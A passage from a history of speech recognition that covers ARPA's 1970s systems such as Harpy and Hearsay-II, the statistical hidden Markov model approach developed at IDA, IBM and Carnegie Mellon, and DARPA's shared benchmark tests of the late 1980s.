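ARPA paid several groups to build rival systems and paid others, such as Haskins Laboratories, to study the acoustics of speech. Four systems reached the final tests in 1976. Each had to search a vast number of possible sentences for the one that best fitted the sound.

Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs, called knowledge sources, for proposing syllables, proposing words, checking grammar, and so on. They communicated only through a shared database, the blackboard, where each could post a guess with a time and a credibility rating. One program's guess could trigger another program. The designers could therefore add or replace a program without rewriting the rest.

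In Hearsay-II, the program that proposed words from the sound found only about 75% of the words the speaker said. Each correct word had about 20 wrong competitors for the same stretch of sound, and on average ranked between fourth and fifth. Hearsay-II therefore looked for short sequences of words that were grammatical and matched the sound well, and used these "islands" as starting points. A scheduler chose which island to extend next.

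In one example, the speaker asked a database of computer science papers, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" After assembling this sentence, Hearsay-II checked alternatives. It extended "are" to phrases such as "are Reddy cited by", "are Hugh Nagel" and "are you always", but none led to a better complete sentence. When it had no promising others left to try, it accepted the original and converted it into an instruction to narrow the current list of papers to those by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

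BBN's system, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), answered questions about a travel budget, such as "List all trips to California this year." Like Hearsay-II, it began by finding likely words and then used a grammar to extend them into phrases. But it had no common blackboard, and a central program called the other components directly. BBN's engineers had developed this arrangement by having people stand in for unfinished components, then replacing the people with programs. One of HWIM's search methods guaranteed that the first complete sentence it found would be the highest-scoring one it could find. Hearsay-II had no such guarantee and could stop too soon, but such a guarantee can require much more searching.

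The System Development Corporation (SDC), a California software company, developed its system partly with the Stanford Research Institute. The institute's part of the design predicted words and checked them against the sound, much as its earlier demonstration with coloured blocks had done. The institute tested this part only with a simulated word recogniser and never got it fully working on a large vocabulary. SDC entered the final tests with its own system for querying a database.

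Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, used a single network instead of separate experts that had to be coordinated. Bruce Lowerre wrote in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, that it came from comparing two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems, Hearsay-I and James Baker's statistical DRAGON. Reddy reports that DRAGON got an average of 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times slower because it examined every path through its network. Harpy kept DRAGON's single-network design, dropped its probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and searched only the most promising paths.

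A separate program built Harpy's network before anyone spoke:

1. It converted the grammar into a network of words, in which every route from start to finish was a permitted sentence.
2. It replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations.
3. It adjusted the joins, because neighbouring words change each other's sounds.

Harpy's network for the 1,011-word task had 15,000 nodes, each representing one speech sound, and took 13 hours of computer time to build. To recognise a sentence, Harpy divided the recording into short segments and looked for the route through the network whose sounds matched them best. It compared the segments with stored patterns based on linear prediction, the method engineers had developed for coding speech.

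### One step of a beam search

Harpy finds a route using a method called beam search. Suppose a much smaller machine accepts only "get" or "cut", followed by "some", "more" or "all". It compares segments with speech sounds, gives each comparison a penalty that is lower for a better match, and adds up the penalties along each route.

After the first word, two routes are still active. "Get" has a total penalty of 10 and "cut" has 14. The next segment sounds like a hiss. The machine compares it with the first sound of every word that could follow:

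| Next sound | Penalty for this segment | Total after "get" | Total after "cut" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "s" in "some" | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| "m" in "more" | 9 | 19 | 23 |
| "aw" in "all" | 12 | 22 | 26 |

The machine can now safely discard "cut". Both words lead to the same three nodes, and whatever follows will add the same penalty to either route, so the route through "cut" will always have the higher total penalty.

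Next, it takes the best total, 12, and drops every node whose total is higher by more than the permitted gap, or beam width. If the beam width is 8, the limit is 20, so it keeps "some" and "more" and drops "all". This can be a mistake, because later sounds might have matched "all" perfectly.

If the next segment sounds like "or", it might add 11 to "some" but only 1 to "more". The totals are then 23 and 20, so "more" is now the better match. A machine that kept only the best route at each step would already have dropped "more", perhaps because of a brief noise on the recording.

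Harpy searched quickly when one route was clearly ahead, because few others remained within the beam. It kept more nodes and slowed down when the sound was difficult and many routes were close together. It typically had to match only about 3% of the network, or some 450 nodes. Lowerre's team set the beam width by trial and error.

### The 1976 results

Erman and colleagues reproduce the final results from a 1979 review that Wayne Lea edited. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence, so a higher number usually means a harder task. The last column gives the computing needed for each second of speech.

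| System | Speakers | Test sentences | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Semantic error | Millions of instructions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harpy | 3 men, 2 women | 184 | 1,011 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1 man | 22 | 1,011 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 3 men | 124 | 1,097 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 1 man | 54 | 1,000 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Hearsay-II has two scores because its designers tried it with two grammars.

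Semantic error measures whether a system understood a sentence, even if it misheard some of the words. Hearsay-II's interpretation counted as correct if it produced the same database query as a perfect transcript would have. In the question about Feigenbaum and Feldman, mishearing "are" as "were" would not necessarily have counted as an error, but mishearing "and" as "or" would have changed the list of papers.

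The two measures can differ widely. Reddy reports a test of Hearsay-II in which 42% of sentences contained at least one error with the looser grammar, but only 26% led to the wrong query. With the tighter grammar, both figures were 16%.

Hearsay-II's 9% error rate is weak evidence that it passed, because it comes from two failures in 22 sentences spoken by one man. The true rate could easily have been above 20%. Harpy's 5% is much stronger evidence, since it was based on about nine failures in 184 sentences from five people.

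Comparing Harpy with HWIM or SDC's system is harder because their tasks differed. At an average point in a sentence, HWIM had to choose among about six times as many words as Harpy did. If that held throughout a seven-word sentence, HWIM would have faced roughly 260,000 times as many possible sentences. It also had no training sentences from its speakers, whereas Harpy had 20 from each. Differences in grammar don't fully explain the results, since SDC's system had fewer words to choose among on average than HWIM and still did worse.

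Another experiment with Hearsay-II shows how much the choice of grammar mattered. With a 250-word vocabulary and a tight grammar, the system misinterpreted 5.9% of 34 sentences. Increasing the vocabulary to 1,011 words under the same type of grammar raised the figure to 11.8%, while keeping the 250 words but loosening the grammar raised it to 20.6%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the grammar was a better indicator of difficulty than the famous 1,000-word target.

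### Was the programme a success?

Reddy called the result one of the few five-year predictions in artificial intelligence that researchers had fulfilled "on time and within budget". Erman and colleagues, whose own system lost to Harpy, agreed that Harpy was the only system that clearly met and exceeded the targets. It did so in a noisy computer terminal room, although the targets required only a quiet room.

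Whether this was an important success depends on how one values the targets. Newell's group had allowed an artificial grammar, and Harpy depended on it. Harpy could recognise only the sentences in its network, and changing the grammar meant rebuilding the network. Reddy acknowledged that the design needed a lot of memory and would be hard to extend to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words.

Both sides also have a point about speed. The target assumed a computer that could perform 100 million instructions a second, on which Harpy would have run faster than real time. But Carnegie Mellon's PDP-10 computers managed about two million at best, so Harpy needed at least 14 seconds to process one second of speech. Reddy's group did get a version to run faster than real time on several tasks by using an experimental computer with many processors. That was encouraging, but none of the four systems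 was ready for use in a cockpit or on a ship.

The result also cast some doubt on the theory behind the programme. Newell's group had expected progress to come from combining many kinds of knowledge, and Hearsay-II was the most elaborate attempt at this. Harpy beat it on the same task and test data, using about a third of the computing. Harpy also contained knowledge of grammar, pronunciation and the joins between words, but its builders had put it all in one form that a simple search could use.

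Even this comparison does not show which design was better. Erman and colleagues attributed Harpy's accuracy to its wider search, but also to better rules for the joins and much more testing. They saw no reason Hearsay-II could not have used the same rules. They had also reorganised Hearsay-II shortly before the deadline.

Some of the experiments did produce the kind of knowledge that Pierce had found lacking. When Hearsay-II's scheduler chose the most promising work first, the system failed to recognize 29% of sentences word for word, against 48% when it ran every program in turn, and it took less than half the time. Carnegie Mellon found that starting from islands worked better than going from left to right, while BBN and Stanford found the opposite. Erman and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the choice of islands. BBN and Stanford had started from single words, while Hearsay-II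 had started from sequences of several words, which were more reliable. Hearsay-II also did worse when it started from single words.

The programme was a poor way to compare laboratories, though, because ARPA had set common targets but had not required a common task, grammar or set of recordings. DARPA's later shared tests addressed this weakness.

The program's most lasting product was probably beam search, which Huang, Baker and Reddy say was for decades the most widely used technique for efficient searching in speech recognition. Hearsay-II's blackboard structure had more influence outside speech recognition. By 1980 researchers had applied it to interpreting data from multiple sensors, working out protein structures and analysing images.

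### Did American funding then stop?

There was a gap in American government funding for speech recognition, but a common account of it has the wrong dates and extent, and its explanation of the cause is probably too certain. In that account, funding stopped in about 1975, largely because of Pierce's criticisms, and resumed in 1986.

ARPA was still funding the programme in 1975, and it continued until the autumn of 1976. BBN's *Speech Understanding Systems*, a progress report to ARPA, puts the firm's contract for the year from October 1974 at $1,041,261. At the workshop of November 1975, ARPA's Major Carlstrom told the researchers that the programme would end in another year. He wanted the work to continue, but doubted that ARPA could fund it at the same level and asked what other agencies planned to spend.

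Several of those agencies were already active. Speakers at the workshop came from Navy, Army and Air Force laboratories, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. Their subjects included isolated-word recognition and possible military systems. After the ARPA programme ended, two Navy centres and NASA's Ames Research Center sponsored another meeting, whose proceedings are NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Applications*. Commander Curran of the Naval Air Development Center, one of the chairmen, traced the meeting partly to the 1975 workshop. The meeting shows that the government was still interested, but not how much money was available, and these projects were probably much smaller than ARPA's.

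ARPA's large programme did stop for about eight years. The National Research Council's history dates the agency's return to 1984, and the proceedings of a February 1986 DARPA workshop, *Speech Recognition*, describe a programme already in full operation. More than 45 people attended, and the researchers presented 17 technical reports.

Pierce's responsibility for the gap is hard to establish. His letter appeared two years before ARPA began its biggest investment in the field and seven years before that investment ended. It may have made officials more reluctant to renew the programme, but the mixed results of 1976 also gave them reason not to.

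DARPA invited four outside experts to assess the new work at the 1986 workshop. They included Lowerre, who had built Harpy and since moved to Hewlett-Packard, and Fred Jelinek of IBM, which had continued its speech recognition research throughout the gap.

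## Did the statistical method come from code-breaking or from industry?

The statistical method had both military and commercial origins. By DARPA's 1986 workshop, Fred Jelinek had spent fourteen years at IBM treating speech recognition as a problem in probability. James Baker had taken the same approach at Carnegie Mellon during the first ARPA programme. Both relied on mathematics from a research institute that worked for the National Security Agency. Their method, which used hidden Markov models, replaced the hand-written rules of the 1970s and remained the basis of most speech recognition until the 2010s.

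### Choosing the most probable words

Let A be the recorded sound and W a possible sequence of words. A statistical recogniser looks for the W with the highest P(W|A), the probability of the words given the sound. Nobody can estimate this by counting, because almost every recording is new. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, splits it into more manageable parts:

P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) ÷ P(A)

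There is only one recording, so P(A) is the same for every candidate and the recogniser can ignore it. It chooses the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W).

The acoustic model gives P(A|W), the probability of the sound if the speaker said these words. The language model gives P(W), the probability of the words before anyone hears the recording. Jelinek (2009) writes in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that both terms originated at IBM.

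Suppose a recording gives "wreck a nice beach" an acoustic probability of 0.004 and "recognise speech" 0.002, while the language model gives them probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001. (Real probabilities are far smaller.) Multiplying the two probabilities for each phrase gives 0.0000004 for "wreck a nice beach" and 0.000002 for "recognise speech", which is therefore five times as likely. Pierce had argued that people follow speech by guessing from what they know. The language model expresses that guess as a probability, which a computer can obtain by counting words in text.

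Information theorists call this the noisy-channel approach, after Claude Shannon's 1948 work. A source produces a message, a channel distorts it, and a receiver has to infer the original. Jelinek wrote that his group thought of this description immediately because he and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory.

### One step through a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model can supply the acoustic probability. At regular intervals, the model moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Each state also produces a symbol at random, and an observer sees only the symbols. In speech, the states roughly correspond to parts of speech sounds, and the symbols to measurements of the sound wave. IBM's first system represented each hundredth of a second of speech with one of 200 symbols.

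A toy model might have two states, consonant and vowel, and two symbols, hiss and tone. It is equally likely to start in either state. The other probabilities are:

| Present state | Gives off hiss | Gives off tone | Next state is consonant | Next state is vowel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Consonant | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Vowel | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The recording begins with a hiss. The probability of starting in the consonant state and hissing is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for the vowel state it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The next symbol is a tone. The forward calculation adds up the ways of reaching each state, then multiplies by the probability of a tone there:

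- Consonant: (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3) × 0.2 = 0.038
- Vowel: (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.248

The sum, 0.286, is the probability that this model produces a hiss and then a tone. The vowel state accounts for 87% of it, so the model is probably now in that state.

The next step needs only these two numbers, however long the recording is. Three seconds of speech at 100 symbols a second allow 2³⁰⁰ paths through the two states, a number with 91 digits. The forward calculation covers all of them with about 1,200 multiplications by transition probabilities. It adds the probabilities of all the paths into each state, whereas the beam search in Harpy kept only the best path into each node.

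Re-estimation, now usually called the Baum–Welch algorithm, estimates the table's probabilities from data. It starts with guesses and runs the forward calculation, then a matching backward calculation from the end of the recording. Combining the two gives the probability, based on the whole recording, that the model made each possible move at each moment. Adding up these probabilities gives expected counts. If the expected counts are 50 steps in the consonant state and 35 moves from there to the vowel state, the new probability of that move is 35/50, or 0.7, replacing the original 0.6. The program updates the other probabilities in the same way and repeats the process.

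In exact arithmetic, no round of training makes the observed data less probable, although the process can settle on values that are not the best possible. Its main advantage for speech is that nobody has to mark where each sound begins and ends, because a recording, its transcript and a pronunciation dictionary are enough.

Young (2013), in *Statistical Modelling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)*, notes that the probabilities of moving between states have little effect on accuracy compared with those describing the sounds. This may help explain why Harpy did so well after its designers dropped DRAGON's transition probabilities.

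### The institute in Princeton

The mathematician Lloyd Welch devised re-estimation around 1963 at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton, whose Communications Research Division worked for the NSA. His colleague Jack Ferguson, who had arrived the year before, described this in detail in *A conversation with John (jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch* (2023).

Welch had only an informal argument that his procedure should improve a model. Leonard Baum, another mathematician at the institute, wanted a proof. He noticed that the probability of the data could be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients. He had a programmer try the procedure on many such polynomials, and the value rose every time. Baum then put the problem to the institute's summer visitors for a year or two until one of them, Jack Eagon, found a proof.

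The Soviet engineer Ruslan Stratonovich had already described the forward and backward calculations, though Ferguson says Welch had never seen his paper. Stratonovich assumed that the model's probabilities were known, while Welch found a way to learn them.

The public evidence that the institute wanted the method for breaking codes is indirect. Ferguson says that Welch had a particular problem in mind and that Baum, Ferguson and others then applied the method to a different one, but he doesn't identify either problem. He also hints that Baum and Welch wrote classified papers together. In a lecture on the algorithm's origins, Welch (2003) introduced the models as descriptions of communication channels whose conditions change. An obituary of Welch from the IEEE Information Theory Society lists cryptanalysis among the algorithm's uses, but does not say it was the first.

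Re-estimation is useful to a cryptanalyst, who has a string of symbols but does not know the process that produced it, because it can infer much about that process from the symbols alone. For example, a two-state model fitted to the letters of English text separates vowels from consonants without any information about which letters are which. Lee Neuwirth, who according to Ferguson coined the name "hidden Markov model", was applying such models to English at the institute by 1969.

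Government censors had to approve anything the institute published, and they approved Baum's papers, which appeared in mathematics journals from 1966. Unlike the design of SIGSALY, the central theorems were therefore available to speech researchers within a few years.

### Who learned what from whom

Baker's debt to the institute is well documented, although accounts differ about how he encountered its work. Rabiner, in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*, says that Baker read Baum's papers. Baker's wife and collaborator Janet wrote in *Speech Technology* magazine that he used techniques "learned at IDA" (the institute). MIT Technology Review's *Enter the Dragon* (1998) says instead that he developed his own technique as an undergraduate, starting from the work of the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. Baker's terminology supports a connection with Baum. In *The DRAGON system*, Baker (1975)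 called his model "a probabilistic function of a Markov process", almost exactly Baum's phrase.

The Bakers were graduate students at Rockefeller University when they took up speech recognition. Rockefeller had neither speech experts nor enough computing power, so in 1972 they moved to Carnegie Mellon. The title page of James Baker's thesis, *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975), lists the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and DARPA as sponsors. Defence money therefore supported both the mathematics and one of its first applications to speech.

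DRAGON used the same kind of model for every source of knowledge, from sounds to sentences, and nested the smaller models inside the larger ones. Huang, Baker and Reddy explain that hidden Markov processes represented each of the six levels of knowledge in Newell's 1971 report. DRAGON's designers changed the form of this knowledge so that a single calculation could weigh all of it. Janet Baker told MIT Technology Review that people objected, "That's not speech or language, that's mathematics!" The magazine exaggerates the system's break with the rest of the programme when it describes DRAGON as having no knowledge of grammar, "Nothing but numbers."

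Linguists made the stronger objection that no natural language is as simple as a Markov process. Huang, Baker and Reddy reply that the model does not require language to be one. If something earlier in the sentence matters, the designer can create separate states to record it. For instance, the designer could record whether the subject was singular or plural by making two copies of the states that follow, one for each case. This is a good answer in principle, but each recorded fact multiplies the number of states, so a practical system can record only a few facts.

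Whether IBM got the method from Baker is harder to establish. Rabiner, a Bell Laboratories researcher, says in his memoir that Jelinek learned of hidden Markov models when the Bakers joined IBM. But decades earlier, in *An introduction to the application of the theory of probabilistic functions*, Levinson, Rabiner and Sondhi (1983) credited Baker and the IBM group with proposing the method independently, both on the basis of Baum's theory. Janet Baker also says that IBM developed it independently.

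The dates do not settle the matter. Rabiner puts the Bakers' move to IBM in the late 1970s, but this is too late, because James Baker's DRAGON article of February 1975 already gives IBM as his address. Jelinek says IBM hired the couple a year before they received their doctorates, which would be about 1974. His group had been at work since 1972, but its main early papers appeared in 1975 and 1976, and Baker wrote one of them with Bahl. IBM probably arrived at the noisy-channel approach on its own, given Jelinek's training. It is uncertain whether IBM was using Baum's re-estimation before Baker came.

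Few other speech groups used the method in the 1970s. In 1980 the institute got special permission to invite outside researchers to Princeton, where Ferguson and his colleagues taught them the theory. Attendees received a volume known as the Blue Book, *Applications of Hidden Markov Models to Text and Speech*. Two of the three attendees from Bell Laboratories then lectured to colleagues there, including Rabiner. Bell researchers extended the method in a series of papers, and Rabiner's 1989 tutorial introduced it to a much wider audience.

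Rabiner calls the 1980 lectures the big breakthrough in popularising the method. That is certainly true of Bell Laboratories, but IBM also taught its methods to outsiders, in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986. Systems based on hidden Markov models won DARPA's 1987 and 1988 contests.

### How IBM came to need so much text

Jelinek recalled that IBM became interested in speech recognition because it feared computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones. Someone suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power, and a task force recommended a research group in 1971. Of the early members Jelinek lists, only four knew anything about speech.

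The group began with an artificial grammar that generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." The grammar fixed the probability of every sentence, so the group did not have to estimate P(W). It also let them measure the difficulty of a task more carefully than ARPA's contractors had. Jelinek called the contractors' branching factor a "false measure" because it counted the permitted words regardless of how likely each one was. IBM instead introduced perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to choose among. If a grammar allows ten equally likely words, the perplexity is 10. If one word has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, the branching factor is still 10 but the perplexity is only about 1.6.

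In about 1978 the group turned to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a 5,000-word vocabulary and a pause after each word. It named the system Tangora, after a champion typist. Spicer (2021), in *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, says the system eventually handled 20,000 words.

The group had no grammar that gave the probabilities of real sentences. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, had promised to "just make a little grammar", but never did. John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, suggested counting sequences of three words, or trigrams. If a collection of letters contains "thank you" 100 times and "thank you for" 80 times, the estimated probability of "for" after "thank you" is 0.8. The language model multiplies the estimates for the words in a sentence to get the probability of the whole sentence.

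A trigram that never occurred in the collection gets a probability of zero, so the product for the whole sentence is zero however well it matches the sound. Liberman (2010) recounts in *Fred Jelinek* that the linguist Noam Chomsky had made a related argument against statistical models in 1957. Presumably neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English, so Chomsky argued that a statistical model would reject both equally, although only the first is grammatical.

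IBM solved this by mixing the trigram frequency with the frequencies of word pairs and single words. Suppose an unseen trigram ends in a word that makes up 0.1% of the text and follows the preceding word 1% of the time. With weights of 0.6 for trigrams, 0.3 for pairs and 0.1 for single words, its probability is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0031. Liberman notes that later research refuted Chomsky's claim as an argument against every statistical model. But the claim had already helped put information theory out of fashion by the time Jelinek joined IBM.

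Mixing frequencies helped with gaps in the data, but a larger collection had fewer gaps. The group summed this up in the slogan "There's no data like more data", which people usually attribute to the IBM physicist Robert Mercer. In 1987 IBM commissioned Lancaster University to mark up the grammatical structure of a large collection of sentences. Jelinek preferred quantity to quality, and wanted intelligent native speakers to do the work instead of linguists because he expected the native speakers' mistakes to cancel out. That year he also visited DARPA to urge it to support a large American collection of text, and he credits the visit with leading to the Linguistic Data Consortium.

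### What the noisy channel left out

Cryptanalysts and information theorists were used to this kind of problem, because both try to recover an original message from a disguised or damaged one. They can make progress without knowing what any message means if they know how often different messages occur and how the cipher or channel changes them.

The approach fitted IBM's dictation task equally well, because a manager dictating a letter wants the words typed. It was less suited to ARPA's original goal, because ARPA had scored Hearsay-II on whether it made the right database query, and the noisy-channel equation has no term for what the speaker wants. A designer can account for some of what the speaker wants by making P(W) depend on the situation, so that a travel system gives place names a higher probability. But the output is still a string of words, and another program has to select an action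 based on it.

Linguistic theory also lost some, but not all, of its influence. The historian Xiaochang Li recalls in *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019) Jelinek's well-known joke that IBM succeeded by firing all the linguists. By Jelinek's own account, the three linguists had been on temporary loan and went back to their old group. The remaining researchers were still "sure" that grammar would improve on trigrams, so they paid for the Lancaster collection. The acoustic model also still relied on phonetics. IBM's dictionary spelled "table" as a sequence of speech sounds, and the system modelled each sound according to its neighbours, since the "oo" in "mood" differs from the one in "cool". About 50 sounds gave 125,000 possible combinations of three, so the group used statistics to decide which ones could share a model.

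### Commercial computing or defence mathematics?

Li (2026) gives IBM the leading role in *Divination Engines*, a history of how language became data. She argues that researchers there and at Bell Laboratories gradually gave up trying to make machines understand language and settled for predicting patterns in it. Green (2026) notes in a review that Li reverses the usual account, in which large collections of data came first and methods for using them followed. In Li's account, IBM adopted methods that needed a lot of data when machine-readable text was still scarce, and those methods created demand for more. Li attributes this to a "commercial imperative to create market demand for more powerful computers".

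Li also explains why the statistical approach met less resistance in speech recognition than elsewhere. Critics could regard speech recognition as signal processing and not as a theory of language, which Li calls the "alibi of acoustics". They could not regard translation that way when IBM applied the same equation to it in 1987, treating a French sentence as an English one that had passed through a noisy channel. An anonymous reviewer rejected the group's first results, writing, "The crude force of computers is not science."

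Jelinek's recollections support Li on IBM's motive for starting the group and on its search for ever more text. The commercial motive is a less convincing explanation of why the group chose statistics. If IBM had only wanted a task that used a lot of computing, hand-written rules would have served, since BBN's rule-based HWIM needed about 18 times as much computing as Harpy for each second of speech. The choice owes more to the people IBM happened to hire, several of whom knew information theory and few of whom knew anything about speech. DRAGON also counts against the commercial explanation, because the Bakers chose a statistical method at a university, on defence money, when they had no computers to sell.

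The commercial setting better explains how IBM used the method. Dictation has no fixed list of permitted sentences, so the group had to estimate the probability of ordinary English, which required a large amount of text. ARPA's contractors could avoid this problem by writing a small grammar for each task.

The institute's most distinctive contribution was a practical method for training the models and a proof that it worked. Speech researchers might later have found such a method elsewhere, since the statisticians Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin published a more general version in 1977. But by then Baker and IBM had been building recognisers for several years.

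IBM also kept speech research going between ARPA's two programmes. It funded the move from artificial sentences to ordinary business English, and by the time ARPA returned to the field, there was a working dictation system based on the statistical method.

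## How did DARPA's shared tests change speech research?

Other laboratories had reason to doubt that IBM's dictation system was better than their own, because each group tested its recogniser on its own recordings and vocabulary, and often counted errors in its own way. In 1987 DARPA began making its contractors test their systems on a shared collection of recordings. The results helped hidden Markov models displace hand-written rules within about two years. Shared tests then spread from speech research to most of artificial intelligence.

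### How a common task works

A recogniser's score on its maker's own data can be very misleading. In the early 1960s, Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Laboratories had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the 1,800 characters on punched cards. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, report that one handwriting recogniser had scored 78.4% in its inventors' own test but only 19.6% on these cards. Highleyman mailed copies of the cards to other laboratories so they could compare their methods directly.

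DARPA's common task added a sponsor, a neutral scorer and regular deadlines. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, describes the mature procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The sponsor consults researchers, then publishes a detailed definition of the task and a plan for evaluating it.
2. Every group receives the same training recordings and transcripts, along with practice test material.
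3. NIST publishes its scoring program, so that groups can also score themselves.
4. NIST releases test recordings that it has held back until then. The groups run their systems on them and return the output.
5. NIST scores the output.
6. The groups meet, see one another's results and explain their methods.

The first tests, which David Pallett ran at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), were less orderly. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* allowed each contractor to use its own scoring software, which caused trouble even over what counted as a word. The reference transcripts had "San Diego" as one word, but BBN's system printed two. In an eight-word sentence, about the average length, a perfect answer could therefore be marked as having one substitution and one insertion, a 25% error rate.

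The bureau then wrote a common scoring program, using the best features of software from BBN, Carnegie Mellon, Texas Instruments and Lincoln Laboratory. Pallett explained the program's remaining bias to the contractors in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*. If a recogniser leaves out one word and adds a wrong one nearby, the program can often align the two strings so that the two errors count as one substitution. The researcher Melvyn Hunt simulated a very poor recogniser with an insertion rate of 100% and a deletion rate of 26.9%. The scoring method put these at 73.2% and 0.16%. The bias was tiny for good recognisers, so the tests tended to understate the gap between good systems and bad ones.

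### Who devised it?

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson write that Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with only a small budget at the time, proposed the method in 1985 to measure what the agency got for its money. In their account, Charles Wayne, who had just come from the NSA, saw the method's potential and organised the first competition in 1987. Orr and Kang credit Wayne and do not mention Sears. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which cites histories by Liberman and Kenneth Church, credits both Wayne and Fred Jelinek of IBM.

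Documents from the time suggest that Sears played a large role. The proceedings of the March 1987 workshop, *Speech Recognition*, name "Commander Sears" as the programme manager and list performance evaluation among the subjects he raised. Wayne was therefore probably not yet in charge when the first results came in. Pallett traced the test procedures to a DARPA draft of December 1985, and he based their structure on one of his bureau's publications. BBN wrote the sentences and several of the standard grammars.

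Jelinek has a weaker claim to credit for the tests, because Pallett and the contractors had begun planning them before he visited DARPA in 1987 to ask for text. IBM's influence is easier to see in the demand for data. Wayne probably contributed most by expanding the tests and keeping other parts of the government interested in paying for them, which he did for much of the next three decades.

The basic idea predated DARPA's shared tests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that Highleyman had outlined many of the principles in his 1959 doctoral thesis. In the paper's view, DARPA added the authority and money to make them the norm.

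### Carnegie Mellon against BBN

Two contractors took the first test. Carnegie Mellon's system, ANGEL, relied heavily on expert knowledge of speech. Separate modules looked for vowels, stops such as "p", and other kinds of sound. The next component found the vowel at the centre of each syllable and proposed words that might fit around it. It used more than 150 hand-written rules for how pronunciations vary, for instance that the "i" in "Columbia" can shrink to a "y". Another component checked whether neighbouring words could join, and a parser assembled the sentence.

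BBN's system, BYBLOS, used hidden Markov models. Like IBM's system, it modelled each sound according to its neighbours. Modelling sounds this way raised word accuracy from 76% to 90% on an earlier task with 334 words and no grammar, according to BBN's final report to DARPA, *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989).

Koch and Peterson say that BBN's system surprised everyone by edging ahead in 1987, then won decisively in 1988 when five more teams took part. The scores suggest that the first result was less close and less fair than this account implies. In March 1987 the two systems were tested on different sentences. BBN's was tested on four speakers, each of whom had already recorded 600 sentences to train it. Carnegie Mellon's was tested on ten speakers who were new to it, which is much harder.

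Carnegie Mellon appears to have been far behind BBN that October. Pallett's notes give figures typical of the worst results without a grammar: 20% of words correct, 78% substitutions, 75% insertions and 1.5% deletions, for a word error rate of about 155%. These figures are almost certainly Carnegie Mellon's, because BBN's error rate averaged 32% in the same condition and Carnegie Mellon was the only other contractor reporting. The gap may have been smaller with a grammar.

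BBN's word error rates fell quickly. In the table, the word-pair grammar had a perplexity of about 60, while "no grammar" means that any of about 1,000 words could occur at each point.

| Test | Word-pair grammar | No grammar |
|---|---:|---:|
| March 1987 | 10.1% | 35% |
| October 1987 | 7.5% | 32% |
| June 1988 | 3.4% | 16.2% |
| February 1989 | 2.9% | 15.3% |

The October figure probably understates BBN's progress, because 40 of the 200 test sentences were ones the system had got wrong in March. The bureau chose them to show improvement on hard cases, but nobody carried out the analysis.

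The organisers also tested the systems live. Visitors had 30 sentences to read into a microphone, waiting for each answer before going on. In March they got through only three to five sentences in half an hour. When Sears, Pallett and Tice DeYoung tried BBN's system in September, each finished all 30 in that time. The system got 4.4% of Sears's words wrong, 5% of Pallett's and 12% of DeYoung's.

By April 1988 Carnegie Mellon was reporting results for a different system, SPHINX, which used hidden Markov models. Reddy, who had led the university's speech work since Hearsay and Harpy, was one of its authors. *The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989) reported word accuracy of 96% with the word-pair grammar and 82% without it. These figures were for speakers SPHINX had not been trained on, whereas BBN's were for speakers its system had been trained on.

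ANGEL mixed rules and statistics, although the contest is often described as one against the other. Some versions of its parser used trigrams, much as IBM did. Its biggest weakness seems to have been in labelling the sounds. On a 324-word task, the system ranked the correct word first 32% of the time, compared with 60% when human experts labelled the sounds from spectrograms instead. The contest was therefore stronger evidence for learning the sounds from data than it was against using rules of grammar.

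Koch and Peterson also write that the winner of a competition would get the grant. This cannot be literally true of the first rounds, because BBN's contract covered all of them, running from April 1985 to July 1989. A bad score could still hurt a laboratory's chances of renewal.

### From naval queries to the evening news

The early contests used Resource Management, a corpus of questions and commands for a naval database. One question was how many ships were in Galveston on May 3rd. After long discussions with staff at the Naval Ocean Systems Center, BBN wrote about 1,000 sentences and turned them into patterns, which it used to generate about 2,850 sentences. Texas Instruments recorded people reading these into a headset microphone. In the main design, 160 people read 40 sentences each, and 12 others read 600 each for training systems on a single voice. *DARPA Resource Management Benchmark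 Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo, 1990) describes a 1990 extension with only four speakers but 2,400 training sentences from each.

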